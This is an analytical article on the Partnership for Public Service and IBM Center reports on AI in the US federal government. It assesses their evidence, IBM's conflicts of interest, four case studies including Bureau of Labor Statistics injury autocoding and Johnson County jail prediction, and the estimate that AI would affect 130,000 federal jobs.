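# The IBM Center and Partnership for Public Service reports on AI in the US government (2018–2019)

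## Who produced the reports and how

Between January 2018 and July 2019, the Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center for The Business of Government published three reports on artificial intelligence (AI) in the US government. The Partnership is a nonprofit in Washington that works on federal management. The IBM Center is a research centre belonging to the technology company IBM. Their first report, *The Future Has Begun* (January 2018), describes four early projects. *More Than Meets AI* (February 2019) is about how AI will affect federal jobs, and *More Than Meets AI Part II* (July 2019) covers risk and public trust. All three reports are short and written for federal managers rather than engineers.

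Much of the reports' advice concerns agencies that manage the rest of the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, directs agencies' budgets and management. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules for federal hiring and job classification. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs much of the government's purchasing and shared technology.

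### The two organisations

Samuel Heyman, a businessman who started his career at the Justice Department, founded the Partnership for Public Service in 2001 to bring new talent into public service, according to its *History and Impact*. He committed $45 million to starting and running it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Best and the Brightest*. The Partnership trains federal managers, ranks agencies as places to work, gives awards to civil servants and presses Congress for changes to the civil service.

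The Partnership for Public Service charges for much of its work. In 2017, the year of the first interviews on AI, fees brought in $8.4 million of its $16.9 million in revenue, according to its *Annual Report 2017* (2018). It also worked for some of the agencies it wrote about. For example, it had been training managers at the Labor Department since 2012, and one of the first report's four cases was about the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is part of that department.

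The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the second Trump administration cancelled most of the Partnership's government contracts within its first few months. Fee income fell from $14.9 million in 2024 to $6.9 million in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report* (2026).

The IBM Center began in 1998 inside the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which planned to give it about $2 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Accounting Firm Creates Fund to Back Studies of Government*. IBM bought the firm's consulting business in 2002, took over the research programme and renamed it. The Center mainly pays academics to write practical reports for government managers. It had produced nearly 350 by 2018, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *20th Anniversary* (2018).

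Steve Kelman, a Harvard professor and former head of federal procurement policy, assessed that work as an outsider in *How IBM supports academic research on the business of government* (Kelman, 2012). He put the typical grant at around $25,000 and judged the papers generally better than consulting firms' in-house research, though usually not rigorous enough for scholarly journals. He was sympathetic to the Center, whose incoming director, Daniel Chenok, had been his student. His praise also applies only partly to the AI reports, because staff of the Partnership and IBM wrote them, not academics on stipends. That makes the reports closer to the in-house research he rated lower.

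Chenok ran OMB's information policy branch and then spent two years as a partner in IBM's consulting arm before taking over the Center in 2012, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Daniel Chenok*. Brookings' *Dan Chenok* also lists him as a "CIO SAGE" at the Partnership, which thanked him in its 2017 annual report for volunteer services.

The two organisations had worked together before on data analysis. The Partnership for Public Service's *From Data to Decisions* (2011) examined how agencies used data to improve their programmes. It drew common practices from seven programmes in eight agencies, including nursing-home oversight and a seat-belt campaign. The Partnership named IBM's analytics consulting practice as its collaborator, while the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2011) described the report as co-sponsored by the Center itself. So IBM's research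 centre and its consulting business were already not clearly separate in 2011. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Data to Decisions II* (2012) summarised a sequel on how to start an analytics programme. The two organisations used almost the same method for AI. They interviewed people who had tried it, told their stories, drew advice from them, and launched the result at an event with officials on the stage.

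### The evidence behind each report

| Report | Question | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First report, January 2018 | What have early AI projects taught the people running them, and how should other agencies start? | Interviews with 14 people from 10 organisations, June to October 2017 |
| Workforce paper, February 2019 | How will AI change federal employees' work and the skills they need? | 43 participants: roundtables in July and October 2018, interviews in October and November 2018 |
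| Risk paper, July 2019 | How can agencies manage the risks of AI and earn trust in it? | 68 participants: four roundtables from July 2018 to May 2019, interviews in spring 2019 |

The three reports drew on 88 named people. Their headcounts add up to 125, but many people were counted more than once, and the first report names only 13 of its 14 interviewees. The risk paper's acknowledgements list 69 people, one more than its stated total. Of these, 34 are also among the workforce paper's 43, including 30 of the 31 who attended that paper's roundtables. Given this overlap, and because both papers' counts start in July 2018, the risk paper's four roundtables almost certainly include the workforce paper's two. Of the 35 people who were new in 2019, 27 attended roundtables and eight gave interviews. Three men contributed to all three reports: Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards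 and Technology, Frank Konieczny of the Air Force and Alexander Measure of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The two 2019 papers drew on the same roundtable and largely reflect the views of the same people, so their agreement is weak confirmation of their claims. Reusing a roundtable is not improper, and the risk paper openly gives the dates.

Separate roundtables dealt with the kinds of problem AI suits, the workforce, AI's links to blockchain and cloud computing, and risks such as bias and security. The organisers also asked about ethics, but most participants found the subject too broad to define, so the risk paper keeps to narrower topics such as bias and explainability.

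The two organisations credited all 43 participants in the workforce paper with "AI expertise". The list includes people who clearly have it, such as Google's research director Peter Norvig, but also the Department of Homeland Security's head of personnel, a Treasury procurement analyst and several congressional aides. The risk paper's list adds an intern from the Internal Revenue Service. Some of these people probably know more than any machine-learning researcher about why an agency cannot hire or buy quickly, but their forecasts of what the technology will do deserve less weight. Neither list includes an officer of a federal employees' union, which is odd because the workforce paper is about employees' jobs.

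Interviews like these, with people who ran the projects, are good evidence of what data a project needed, where it stalled and how staff reacted, little of which reaches official documents. They are poor evidence of whether the project worked. The people interviewed for the first report were "in charge of AI research, application or development", so the success stories come largely from those with the most reason to tell them. Fourteen interviews also cannot show how common such projects were across the government or what share of them failed.

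The choice of cases adds further bias. The two organisations picked them to cover a variety of government activities and for "the availability of information". The second criterion favours projects with good publicity, because they are easier to study than ones an agency quietly dropped. The first report calls its cases "works in progress, not end results", and several of the benefits it describes were still plans at the time.

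The series' estimate that AI would affect some 130,000 federal employees came from published occupational data, not from the roundtables.

### What the reports meant by AI

The first report defines AI as "computers that simulate human abilities and perform tasks that people typically do". Its examples are reading a document for its meaning, recognising what is in an image, and making decisions. It names four related concepts: cognitive computing, predictive analytics, robotic process automation and machine learning.

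Machine learning means software that learns patterns from past data instead of following rules written by hand. Predictive analytics uses past data to estimate what will happen next, and includes ordinary statistical methods much older than modern AI. Robotic process automation is simpler and, in its basic form, learns nothing; a program follows steps that a person laid down, such as copying figures from one form to another. IBM's consultants called their own AI work "cognitive", and the word appears in the job titles of several IBM staff on the project teams.

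With a definition this broad, readers learn very little about an agency's software from the statement that it "uses AI". It is also easy to mistake evidence about one technique for evidence about another. A program that reliably fills in forms doesn't show that a different program can interpret procurement law, yet both count as AI succeeding in government. Since the 2011 study had already defined analytics to include predictive models, a project could be relabeled from "analytics" to "AI" with no change to its code.

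This problem most affects two of the large figures at the front of the first report, neither of which, as the report presents them, separates learning systems from simpler automation. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that AI could save the government up to 1.2 billion working hours and $41.1 billion a year. A survey by the software company ServiceNow found that 77 percent of federal managers expected their agencies to need more AI, but the survey's title refers to "automation". The case studies are clearer because the report specifies that three of the four organisations used machine learning.

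Both 2019 papers use a tighter definition of AI: "machines and software able to perform tasks we typically associate with humans". They describe machine learning as a subset of AI and drop the list of related concepts. The definition is still loose, though, as their examples of what AI does still include transferring information from paper into computers.

### IBM's interest and the Partnership's safeguard

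IBM sold AI, under the brand name Watson, to the kind of organisation the reports advised. Its promotional article *Putting citizens at the center of government services with AI* describes one agency where Watson Assistant removed the need for staff to answer some 6,200 calls a month. Claude Yusti, the executive in IBM's consulting arm responsible for selling Watson to government, was on all three project teams. The first report lists him as Federal Cognitive Solutions Leader, and the 2019 papers list him as partner for the "Public Sector Watson AI and Data Platform". Other IBM consultants joined him in 2019. Each report also includes a paragraph promoting the consulting arm.

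The Partnership supplied most of each team, including the project lead and the writer. The back page also showed IBM's part in the work. The reports disclosed IBM's links to their examples less consistently. The first report notes that contractors on the Air Force project used Watson. The workforce paper's conclusion illustrates recent progress in AI with a machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and systems that simplify government procurement. The quiz winner was IBM's Watson, and the procurement example matches the Air Force project, but the paper doesn't mention IBM in connection with either.

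In the first report, the Partnership said that it kept editorial control and that its donors were diverse enough that "no single person, entity or industry can unduly influence" its research. This is convincing in the case of IBM's money. According to the Partnership's donor list, the IBM Center gave between $50,000 and $99,999 in 2017. That was less than one percent of the Partnership's revenue that year, too little to give it a reason to bend its findings.

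The claim about industries is harder to accept. Foundations and wealthy families gave a good deal, but the donors of $100,000 or more also included Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte, Grant Thornton and McKinsey, and Microsoft and Salesforce were in the same bracket as the IBM Center. These firms compete with one another, but they all benefit when agencies buy more technology and advice about it, so having a wide range of donors does little to protect against a bias that many of them share. Deloitte was both a top-tier donor and the source of the $41.1 billion figure.

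This is more likely to have affected what the two organisations thought to ask than to have made the interviews false. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *The Future Has Begun Report* (2018), the post announcing the first report, lists the report's questions: what the pioneers had learned, how leaders could benefit from AI, and how to get started. The list does not include whether a given agency would do better with a cheaper fix, or with none, although the report does warn that AI is not right for every task.

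### Joint work after the reports

The partners kept promoting the series, including at an October 2018 event for government leaders held by the IBM Center and IBM's centre for analytics, AI and automation (IBM Center for The Business of Government, *AI Event*, 2018). A Partnership vice president led the panel on the first report. Yusti led another, on a separate IBM Center study by Professor Kevin Desouza. The two organisations later interviewed Desouza for both 2019 papers.

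In February 2020 the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2020) ran edited excerpts from the series in its magazine, and wrote in the introduction that the joint effort had "culminated" in three reports, which suggests that the series was complete. The two organisations continued to collaborate. The Partnership for Public Service's *Perspectives on the ethical use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) summarises a roundtable with the IBM Center on ethical AI and the delivery of benefits. IBM's global leader for Trustworthy AI helped give the keynote and wrote her own account of it (Boinodiris, 2024). The roundtable was one session in a series that the IBM Center supported with Boston Consulting Group and Deloitte, according to the Partnership's *Lessons on Equitable and Effective AI for Public Health*. Neither publisher mentions a fourth joint report in these accounts. The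 accounts don't rule one out, but the earlier partnership alone isn't enough evidence to count a later AI publication by either organisation as part of the series.

The Partnership's own AI work has grown, with money from other technology companies. In October 2024 it announced a $10 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for a "Center for Federal AI" (Partnership for Public Service, 2024). The centre opened on 25 March 2025 as the AI Center for Government, serving state and local officials as well as federal ones. In *Launching the AI Center for Government*, Ives (2025) thanked Google.org and Microsoft as founding supporters. The centre trains public-sector leaders in AI and runs programmes to develop technical talent. In 2025 it spent $565,689, about two percent of the Partnership's total expenses.

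## Four projects in the first report and what became of them

The first report describes four projects: software that plans patrols, a program that sorts accounts of workplace injuries, a model that predicts who will go to jail, and a question-answering tool for Air Force buyers. All four were unfinished in January 2018. Other publications contain enough measurements of the injury and jail projects to check what the two organisations wrote about them.

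### Patrols at an airport and in wildlife parks

In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport did not have enough officers to staff checkpoints on all eight access roads at all times. If the checkpoints had followed a fixed timetable, an attacker could have picked an unguarded road. A team at the University of Southern California wrote software that identified likely targets and recommended randomised checkpoints and patrols. The Coast Guard later used a version for its boat patrols, and the Transportation Security Administration used one to assign air marshals to flights, according to the Partnership for Public Service and IBM Center for The Business of Government. They describe this work as successful but give no measure of it. Success would be hard to measure because attacks on airports are so rare that their absence is little evidence that the software prevented any.

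The team then adapted the idea to poaching, with money from the National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office. Its Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) first uses a machine-learning model to estimate where poachers will strike next, based on records of past snares, the terrain and animal activity. If rangers went to the likeliest spot every day, poachers would learn to go elsewhere. PAWS therefore varies the routes using game theory, the study of situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

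A made-up example shows why varying patrols helps. Suppose rangers can patrol one of two sites each day, a poacher's catch is worth 2 at site A and 1 at site B, and a patrol stops all poaching at its site. If the rangers always guard A, the poacher goes to B and gains 1 every time. If they guard A on two days out of three, chosen at random, and B on the others, the poacher can expect to gain only 2/3 at either site.

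Rangers tried PAWS in Uganda, and in Malaysia until the funding ran out. Milind Tambe, the professor behind the project, said PAWS led them to dozens of antelope and elephant traps at two locations within a month. That is encouraging, but there is no count of what the rangers would have found on their usual routes. Tambe also said more research was needed to learn whether PAWS was reducing poaching in Uganda. Finding more snares could mean that poaching is falling, or just that rangers are searching better while poachers move to quieter areas. Rangers can also record snares only where they have walked, so a model trained on their records may wrongly predict that a rarely patrolled area is safe.

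The trials showed that the researchers, working in California, had made the basic mistake of not accounting for terrain. The first version sent rangers straight between points regardless of rivers and hills. The team then added elevation and animal paths to the route planning.

### Coding injuries at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys around 200,000 businesses a year about injuries and illnesses at work. It receives about 300,000 written accounts, and to count them it has to turn each one into standard codes. Reading and coding them took staff about 25,000 hours a year, or five minutes per account, plus more time for checking. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, gives this example of an account of a nurse who was helping a patient into a wheelchair:

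| Item on the form | Employer's answer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | RN | Occupation 29-1141 (registered nurse) |
| What happened | Patient slipped and employee tried to catch her | Event 7143 (overexertion in catching) |
| Injury or illness | Strained lower back | Nature 1233 (strain) and part of body 322 (lower back) |
| Source | Patient | Source 574 (patient) |

There is also a sixth code for a secondary source of injury, which most cases don't need.

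People did all of this coding before survey year 2014, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. The Bureau then brought in autocoding, which means using software to assign the codes. Its first system had a separate statistical model for each of the five main codes. Each model gave every possible code *k* a probability:

p(k) = exp(b_k + w_k · x) / Σ_j exp(b_j + w_j · x)

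Here *x* represents the words, word pairs and other details in the account, *w_k* contains their weights as evidence for code *k*, and *b_k* is a constant. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model learned its weights from accounts that staff had already coded.

The computer assigned a code only if the code's probability was above a threshold, and people coded the remaining cases. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains that the Bureau set the threshold by comparing different values on a sample that experts had coded and looking for the one that gave the best overall quality. The Bureau also held back some cases to keep checking the system.

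The first report puts the computer's share at 5 percent of all codes in 2014. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives 26 percent for that year, but only for occupation codes. The computer assigned none of the other four main codes, and 26 divided by five is about 5, so the figures agree. The same method gives 50 percent for 2016, in line with the first report's "nearly 50 percent". The averages below are calculated from the Bureau's figures:

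| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Event | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 14% | 50% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 59% | 81% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% | 84% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% | 65% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 95% | 91% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
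| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 81% | 82% |

The first report also claims that the computer was more accurate on average than a trained human coder, and the evidence for this is good. The Bureau took 1,000 cases from 2011, had three experts in different regions recode each one without seeing the original codes, and had its national office settle disagreements. Judged against the experts' codes, the original manual codes were right 68 percent of the time for occupation and 52 percent for event, while the first autocoder was right 75 and 61 percent of the time. The manual codes had already gone through automatic checks and state and national review, so the autocoder was more accurate than the full manual process, including its reviews.

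Human scores are low partly because the work is ambiguous. A "firefighter/paramedic", for instance, could fit either of two occupation codes, with no obvious way to choose. Two experts coding the same account agree only about 70 percent of the time, according to Oh (2024) in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*.

The Bureau has since replaced the first system twice. That system relied mainly on single words and pairs of words, so it struggled with context. Oh gives the example of distinguishing a man falling on a car from a car falling on a man. Measure built a neural network that reads each word letter by letter, which helps with misspellings, then interprets it using the surrounding words and produces all six codes together. The network made 24 percent fewer errors than the first autocoder and 39 percent fewer than the manual process. It also did better than either on a score that weights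 rare and common codes equally, though all three scored much lower on it.

Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (May 2019) reported that the switch to neural networks had begun that year and that the computer was assigning roughly 85 percent of the main codes. That matches the Bureau's early estimate for survey year 2018, but its later table puts the figure at 81 percent. In 2021 the Bureau moved to a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. It took an open-source language model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on injury accounts.

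The drop in 2020 was probably due to COVID-19, although the Bureau's table gives no reason for it. The disease had no injury code of its own, so staff filed it under "other diseases due to viruses", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*. The National Safety Council, a US safety nonprofit, counted 390,020 such cases in 2020, a third of all cases in which someone missed work, and none in 2019. The autocoder had almost no examples to learn from. If it had coded none of these cases and the rest at its 2019 rate, its average share would have fallen to about 56 percent, so COVID-19 is more than enough to explain a fall to 65 percent. It explains less well why the autocoder's share of occupation codes fell as sharply as its share of the others, since a nurse's job is no harder to code when the nurse has COVID-19. Perhaps staff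 coded whole cases by hand, or something else also contributed.

The fall in 2023, the latest year in the table, probably has a different cause. According to the National Safety Council, a revised manual of injury codes took effect with that year's data. The figures for all the injury codes in the table fell, while the figure for occupation, which uses a separate classification, rose. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might force the Bureau to return to manual coding until it had enough new examples.

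These percentages overstate the labour saved, because someone still has to read any account with even one code the software did not assign, and those codes are the hard ones. The first report forecast a modest saving of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of hours out of 25,000. Alexander Measure, the Bureau economist who wrote the 2017 paper, told Nextgov that staff were spending more time contacting companies and reviewing codes. *Current Scope of AI Implementations at BLS* (Oh 2024) reports that the Bureau has also extended autocoding to job titles and to products and services. This project has the clearest record of success of the four.

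### Predicting jail in Johnson County

Officials in Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to reach people with mental health problems before they returned to jail. In 2016 the county gave researchers at the University of Chicago records from its jail, courts, ambulance service and mental health centre. These agencies rarely shared data, so a caseworker might not know that a client had gone to jail.

In *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (2017), Salomon, Bauman and colleagues turned the records into 252 features, such as age, number of past jail bookings and time between contacts with public services. Their model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. They chose the model using data up to 2014, then used it to identify the 200 people most likely to enter jail in 2015, of whom 102 did.

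The first report calls this "500 percent more accurate" than picking people at random. Salomon and colleagues wrote "nearly 500%" and showed the random rate only on a graph. If 51 percent is six times the random rate, that rate is 8.5 percent; if "500 percent" loosely means five times, it is about 10 percent. So of 200 people picked at random, about 17 to 20 would have gone to jail.

A simple rule is a fairer comparison than random selection, because nobody would run an outreach programme by lottery. Choosing 200 people who had been in jail in the past year would have found about 80 who returned, and adding one more feature raised that to 84. The model's advantage over a simple rule was therefore about 20 people. The first report gives this comparison as "25 percent more accurate". It describes the rules as what caseworkers typically do, but the researchers had simulated them and had not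 observed caseworkers. The model was also better at finding people who would spend a long time in jail. The 200 people it chose spent 6,762 days in jail in 2015, 37 percent more than the group chosen by the better simple rule.

None of this shows that outreach keeps anyone out of jail. The model ranks people by risk, and those at highest risk aren't necessarily the ones a phone call will help most. Outreach might barely change the prospects of someone with an 80 percent chance of returning to jail, yet halve the risk for someone at 30 percent. Testing whether outreach works requires comparing people who get it with a similar group who don't. Improvement after outreach isn't enough evidence, because if a programme picks people when their lives are going especially badly, some will improve anyway.

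*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. Three of the county staff interviewed for the first report co-wrote it. From May 2019 to January 2020, the researchers randomly assigned people to outreach or to a control group, which kept access to the county's existing services. All had left jail within the past three years and had some history of mental health or substance problems. Each month the county's crisis team received 100 names: 40 from the top of the risk ranking, 40 from the middle and 20 from the lower end. The team did not know who was in which group. Staff phoned each person and then visited their home, but during the pandemic they sent a letter instead of visiting.

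By this time the model had been updated, and its predictions proved accurate. In a final check on historical data, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest returned to jail within a year. Simply ranking people by their bookings in the previous year would still have come close, identifying about 73. In the trial's control group, 51 percent of the high-risk people returned to jail, far more than in the other two groups.

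The effects of outreach on the high-risk group were less certain:

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered a county mental health programme | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
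| Returned to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the increase in the use of mental health services meets that standard. For returns to jail, the outcome the model was built to predict, the standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 12 points fewer to 5 points more. The fall of nearly 12 days in jail would be important if real, but its range also just includes zero. More people in the middle and lower groups used services too, but the effects on arrests and jail were small, with some increases and some decreases.

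The pandemic cut monthly jail bookings by about 40 percent, which made the results harder to interpret. Most of the estimated benefits were larger among people who joined before October 2019, but splitting the group left too few people to be sure. The paper is also unfinished. It gives the number of participants as 3,221, but the groups in its table add up to 1,523, and its writers' notes to each other are still in the text. It is reasonable to conclude that outreach got more high-risk people into care, but it is still unknown whether it kept them out of jail.

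The first report left the question of bias in who gets help for later work, as did Salomon and colleagues. Rodolfa and colleagues cite their own later finding that, among people who did return to jail, the model had picked white people for outreach at a 50 percent higher rate than others. That could mean reaching 30 percent of the white people who needed help but only 20 percent of the rest. Because the list leads to an offer of care, the harm is in being left off it. The researchers could remove the gap, with no loss of overall accuracy, by setting a different cut-off score for each group. If the county used the same scores to decide whom to police, the harm would be in being on the list, and the county would need a different test of fairness.

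The first report predicted a full rollout later in 2018. Rodolfa and colleagues, whose latest data are from January 2021, were still working towards one.

### The Air Force's purchasing assistant

The Air Force spent around $53 billion on goods and services in fiscal 2017, under thousands of pages of federal and defence rules. Frank Konieczny, its chief technology officer, said buyers tended to reuse the type of contract they already knew, even when another would suit the purchase better. Small firms sometimes stayed away because the rules were complex.

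The planned tool would let a contracting officer ask, for instance, whether a fixed-price contract was allowed for a certain purchase. A company could ask which contracts it was eligible to bid on. To prepare the tool, staff and contractors were uploading regulations, past contracts and training guides, and experts were to teach the system what the terms meant. The Air Force hoped to release it online and as a phone app later in 2018.

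The first report discloses only in a footnote that the two small businesses building the tool used Watson, so readers who skip footnotes would miss that the case advertises an IBM product. The case also has the least evidence, with no accuracy figures, no account from a contracting officer who had tried the tool and no estimate of time saved. Konieczny's claim that AI gives "a true representation of the terms and conditions" of a contract was a hope at that stage. A fair test would have asked the tool questions with known answers and checked how often it was wrong, since a confident mistake about procurement law could do more harm than a slow search through the rules.

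### How the advice on getting started holds up

The first report advised agencies to start small, and the injury project best supports that advice. The Bureau began with the easiest occupation codes, such as turning "RN" into "registered nurse", and expanded as the results came in. Its leaders also explained the change to worried staff and taught them how machine learning works. In the poaching project, small trials revealed the problem with terrain before wider use. But a small trial can easily miss a modest benefit, as Johnson County found. To learn whether a programme works, an agency may have to start bigger than feels comfortable or run the trial for longer.

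The report's example for this advice is also confusing. The report says Johnson County began with only a couple of types of information, such as name and date of birth, but its case study describes a model with 252 types.

The warning about upfront investment proved only partly right. According to Nextgov, the Bureau's software was free, Measure learned machine learning from cheap online courses, and the first systems took a few weeks to train. The main investment was the earlier years of manual coding, which produced about 1.3 million examples for the later neural network. An agency without similar past work would probably have to invest much more.

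That supports the report's advice to secure good data, which is the soundest of the three. But the advice treats data mainly as something to gather before starting, and the Bureau's experience since 2020 suggests that this is too narrow. A new disease, and probably a new code book, made some of the Bureau's examples out of date, and people had to take back part of the work.

The list of steps leaves out comparing the system with a simple rule and testing the resulting programme against a control group, both of which mattered in Johnson County. Salomon and colleagues had already recommended the comparison in 2017, on the grounds that complex systems cost governments more to build and maintain.

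## The estimate that AI would affect 130,000 federal employees

In their February 2019 paper on the workforce, the Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center for The Business of Government estimated that over 130,000 federal employees worked in occupations that AI was likely to affect. They also predicted that federal employees would spend less time on administrative work and give the public more personal service, and that many more of them would need technical and data skills.

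### The predictions and Deloitte's figures

The first prediction depends on how much federal work is routine. According to the workforce paper, federal employees spend about 10 percent of their time documenting information, and "up to 30 percent", or a day and a half each week, once other administrative duties are added. The second prediction rests on the finding that employees spend only 2 percent of their time, less than an hour a week, communicating with people outside their agencies. AI would take over paperwork and leave them more time for visa applicants or grant recipients. The third prediction follows from the other two. A claims specialist who no longer copies out forms would need to know enough statistics to work out why a system had recommended rejecting a claim. Yet only 53.3 percent of federal employees were satisfied with the training for their current jobs, 12.7 points below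 the private sector.

The time figures come from *How much time and money can AI save government?*, by the Deloitte researchers Viechnicki and Eggers. They used national surveys that ask workers how often they do each task in their occupation, and did not observe federal employees. They converted the survey answers into hours by counting each occasion as one hour, however long it took, so a weekly task counted as 52 hours a year and a daily task as 260. They then applied the results to federal occupations and scaled down the totals. This method is enough to show that record-keeping takes a lot of time, but the percentages are rough.

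The 30 percent figure is the most doubtful. In their text, Viechnicki and Eggers used 30 percent for the time AI could free within five to seven years, and put "noncore" work at 21 percent. The two organisations may have added up categories from a Deloitte chart, though they didn't show the sum, or they may have confused the two figures. The 2 percent figure is also easy to misread because it leaves out much of a nurse's time with patients. Deloitte counted "assisting and caring for others" separately, as one of the five most time-consuming federal activities.

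Deloitte was also the source of the first report's claim that AI could save 1.2 billion hours and $41.1 billion a year. That was the highest of three scenarios:

| Investment in AI | Federal hours freed per year | Share of all hours | Value in salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.7 million | 2.23% | $3.3 billion |
| Medium | 634 million | 14.63% | $21.6 billion |
| High | 1.2 billion | 27.86% | $41.1 billion |

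The first report kept the words "up to" but omitted the condition of high investment. FedScoop's *AI could save agencies $41B annually* included that condition. Viechnicki and Eggers called the medium scenario realistic, and it is worth about half as much as the high-investment scenario.

Their simulation drew a random change in hours for each of 19,125 tasks. The average change was zero for tasks in occupations that need social skills, creativity or the ability to handle irregular physical surroundings. For other tasks it was a base figure divided by the task's importance. In the high scenario the base figure was a fall of 200 percent, which sounds impossible but follows from Deloitte's formula for change:

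fall = (t₁ − t₂) / ((t₁ + t₂) / 2)

In this formula, t₁ is the hours before and t₂ is the hours after. If a task disappears, t₂ is zero and the fall is 200 percent. Deloitte's evidence for a fall that large came from one Army laboratory, which automated the testing of silicon wafers and made it 60 times faster, a fall of 193 percent by this formula. The $41.1 billion estimate therefore extrapolates from one laboratory to a large part of the government. It also values the freed hours at employees' pay without subtracting the cost of the technology.

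### How the two organisations reached 130,000

The 130,000 estimate started from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) and did not use Deloitte's method. The Oxford study gave 702 occupations a probability of computerisation, from 0 for a job that computers could not take over to 1 for one that they could. First-line supervisors of mechanics scored 0.003 and mathematical technicians 0.99.

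The two researchers later explained their method in *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018). Machine-learning experts had judged whether 70 occupations were automatable, based on descriptions of their tasks. An algorithm then learned which job features, such as how much negotiating is involved, went with the experts' answers, and used them to predict scores for the other 632 occupations.

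The Partnership and the IBM Center turned these scores into a federal headcount in four steps:

1. They kept occupations with a score of 0.9 or higher.
2. They looked these up in a table from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which links national job codes to the government's own occupational series. An occupational series is the four-digit category under which the government classifies a position. For example, the table links "Telephone Operators", code 43-2021, to series 0382, "Telephone Operating".
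3. They dropped every occupation without a direct match to a single series.
4. They counted everyone in the remaining series in FedScope, OPM's employment database, for fiscal 2017.

The estimate covered more than 80 occupations and 130,000 people, or about 6 percent of the federal civilian workforce. Two outside experts reviewed the method in advance, and two Partnership employees checked the data.

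The workforce paper doesn't list the occupations, but the Partnership's president, Max Stier, gave the largest groups in an Axios article, *AI will chip away at 130,000 federal jobs in the next decade*. He counted about 20,000 tax examiners and agents at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 13,000 accountants, 12,000 auditors, 5,600 paralegals and 3,000 food inspectors. Only about 3 percent of the total were blue-collar workers.

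Two choices in the method lowered the total. Dropping inexact matches removed whole occupations, however high their scores, and the paper doesn't give the number of employees this excluded. The cut-off was also stricter than Frey and Osborne's, which classed occupations as high-risk from 0.7. The paper counted everyone in an occupation, but only if the occupation scored at least 0.9.

Counting whole occupations raised the total. If software could take over a third of an accountant's tasks, the method would still count the accountant as one affected employee, just as it would count a telephone operator whose switchboard was gone. Viechnicki and Eggers had warned against counting by occupation because new technology usually replaces particular tasks first. They gave mapmaking as an example. The US Geological Survey, the federal mapping agency, now employs a tenth as many cartographers as it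 did at the peak of paper maps. But federal, state and local governments together employed 5,240 cartographers and related specialists in 2015, up from 2,140 in 1999.

The Deloitte researchers also ranked federal occupations by the automation potential of their tasks and the number of people in them. By coincidence, the top 20 occupations included 130,591 people, almost the same as the workforce paper's total. But a third of those people did manual work such as cleaning, food service and painting, compared with 3 percent of the people in Stier's count. So the similar totals aren't evidence that the two methods identified the same jobs.

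### What the published table leaves out

The workforce paper includes a table of the ten agencies with the largest shares of staff in the affected occupations. In order of headcount, they are:

| Agency | Employees affected | Share of its workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 28,664 | 36% |
| Defense | 16,183 | 17% |
| Transportation | 5,273 | 9% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 975 | 22% |
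| Housing and Urban Development | 670 | 8% |
| Government Publishing Office | 490 | 28% |
| Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation | 178 | 19% |
| Federal Election Commission | 45 | 14% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 38 | 18% |
| Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board | 25 | 9% |

These rows, the only breakdown by agency, add up to 52,541 people, so about 77,500 of the 130,000 worked elsewhere. The paper chose agencies by the share of their employees affected, so its table includes the Merit Systems Protection Board, with 38 affected employees, and omits any large agency where the share was below about 8 percent.

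The Defense row is also misleading because its label suggests the whole department, but it almost certainly covers only part of it. If 16,183 people were 17 percent of the workforce, the department would have about 95,000 civilian employees, but it has several times as many. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* treats the department as four parts, the Army, Navy, Air Force and the rest of Defense, which together employ one in three federal civilians. OPM's data list the four separately, and the row almost certainly covers only the last. Applying 17 percent to all of Defense would give well over 100,000 people, which would leave almost no room for the other agencies in the total.

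### The dispute over the Oxford scores

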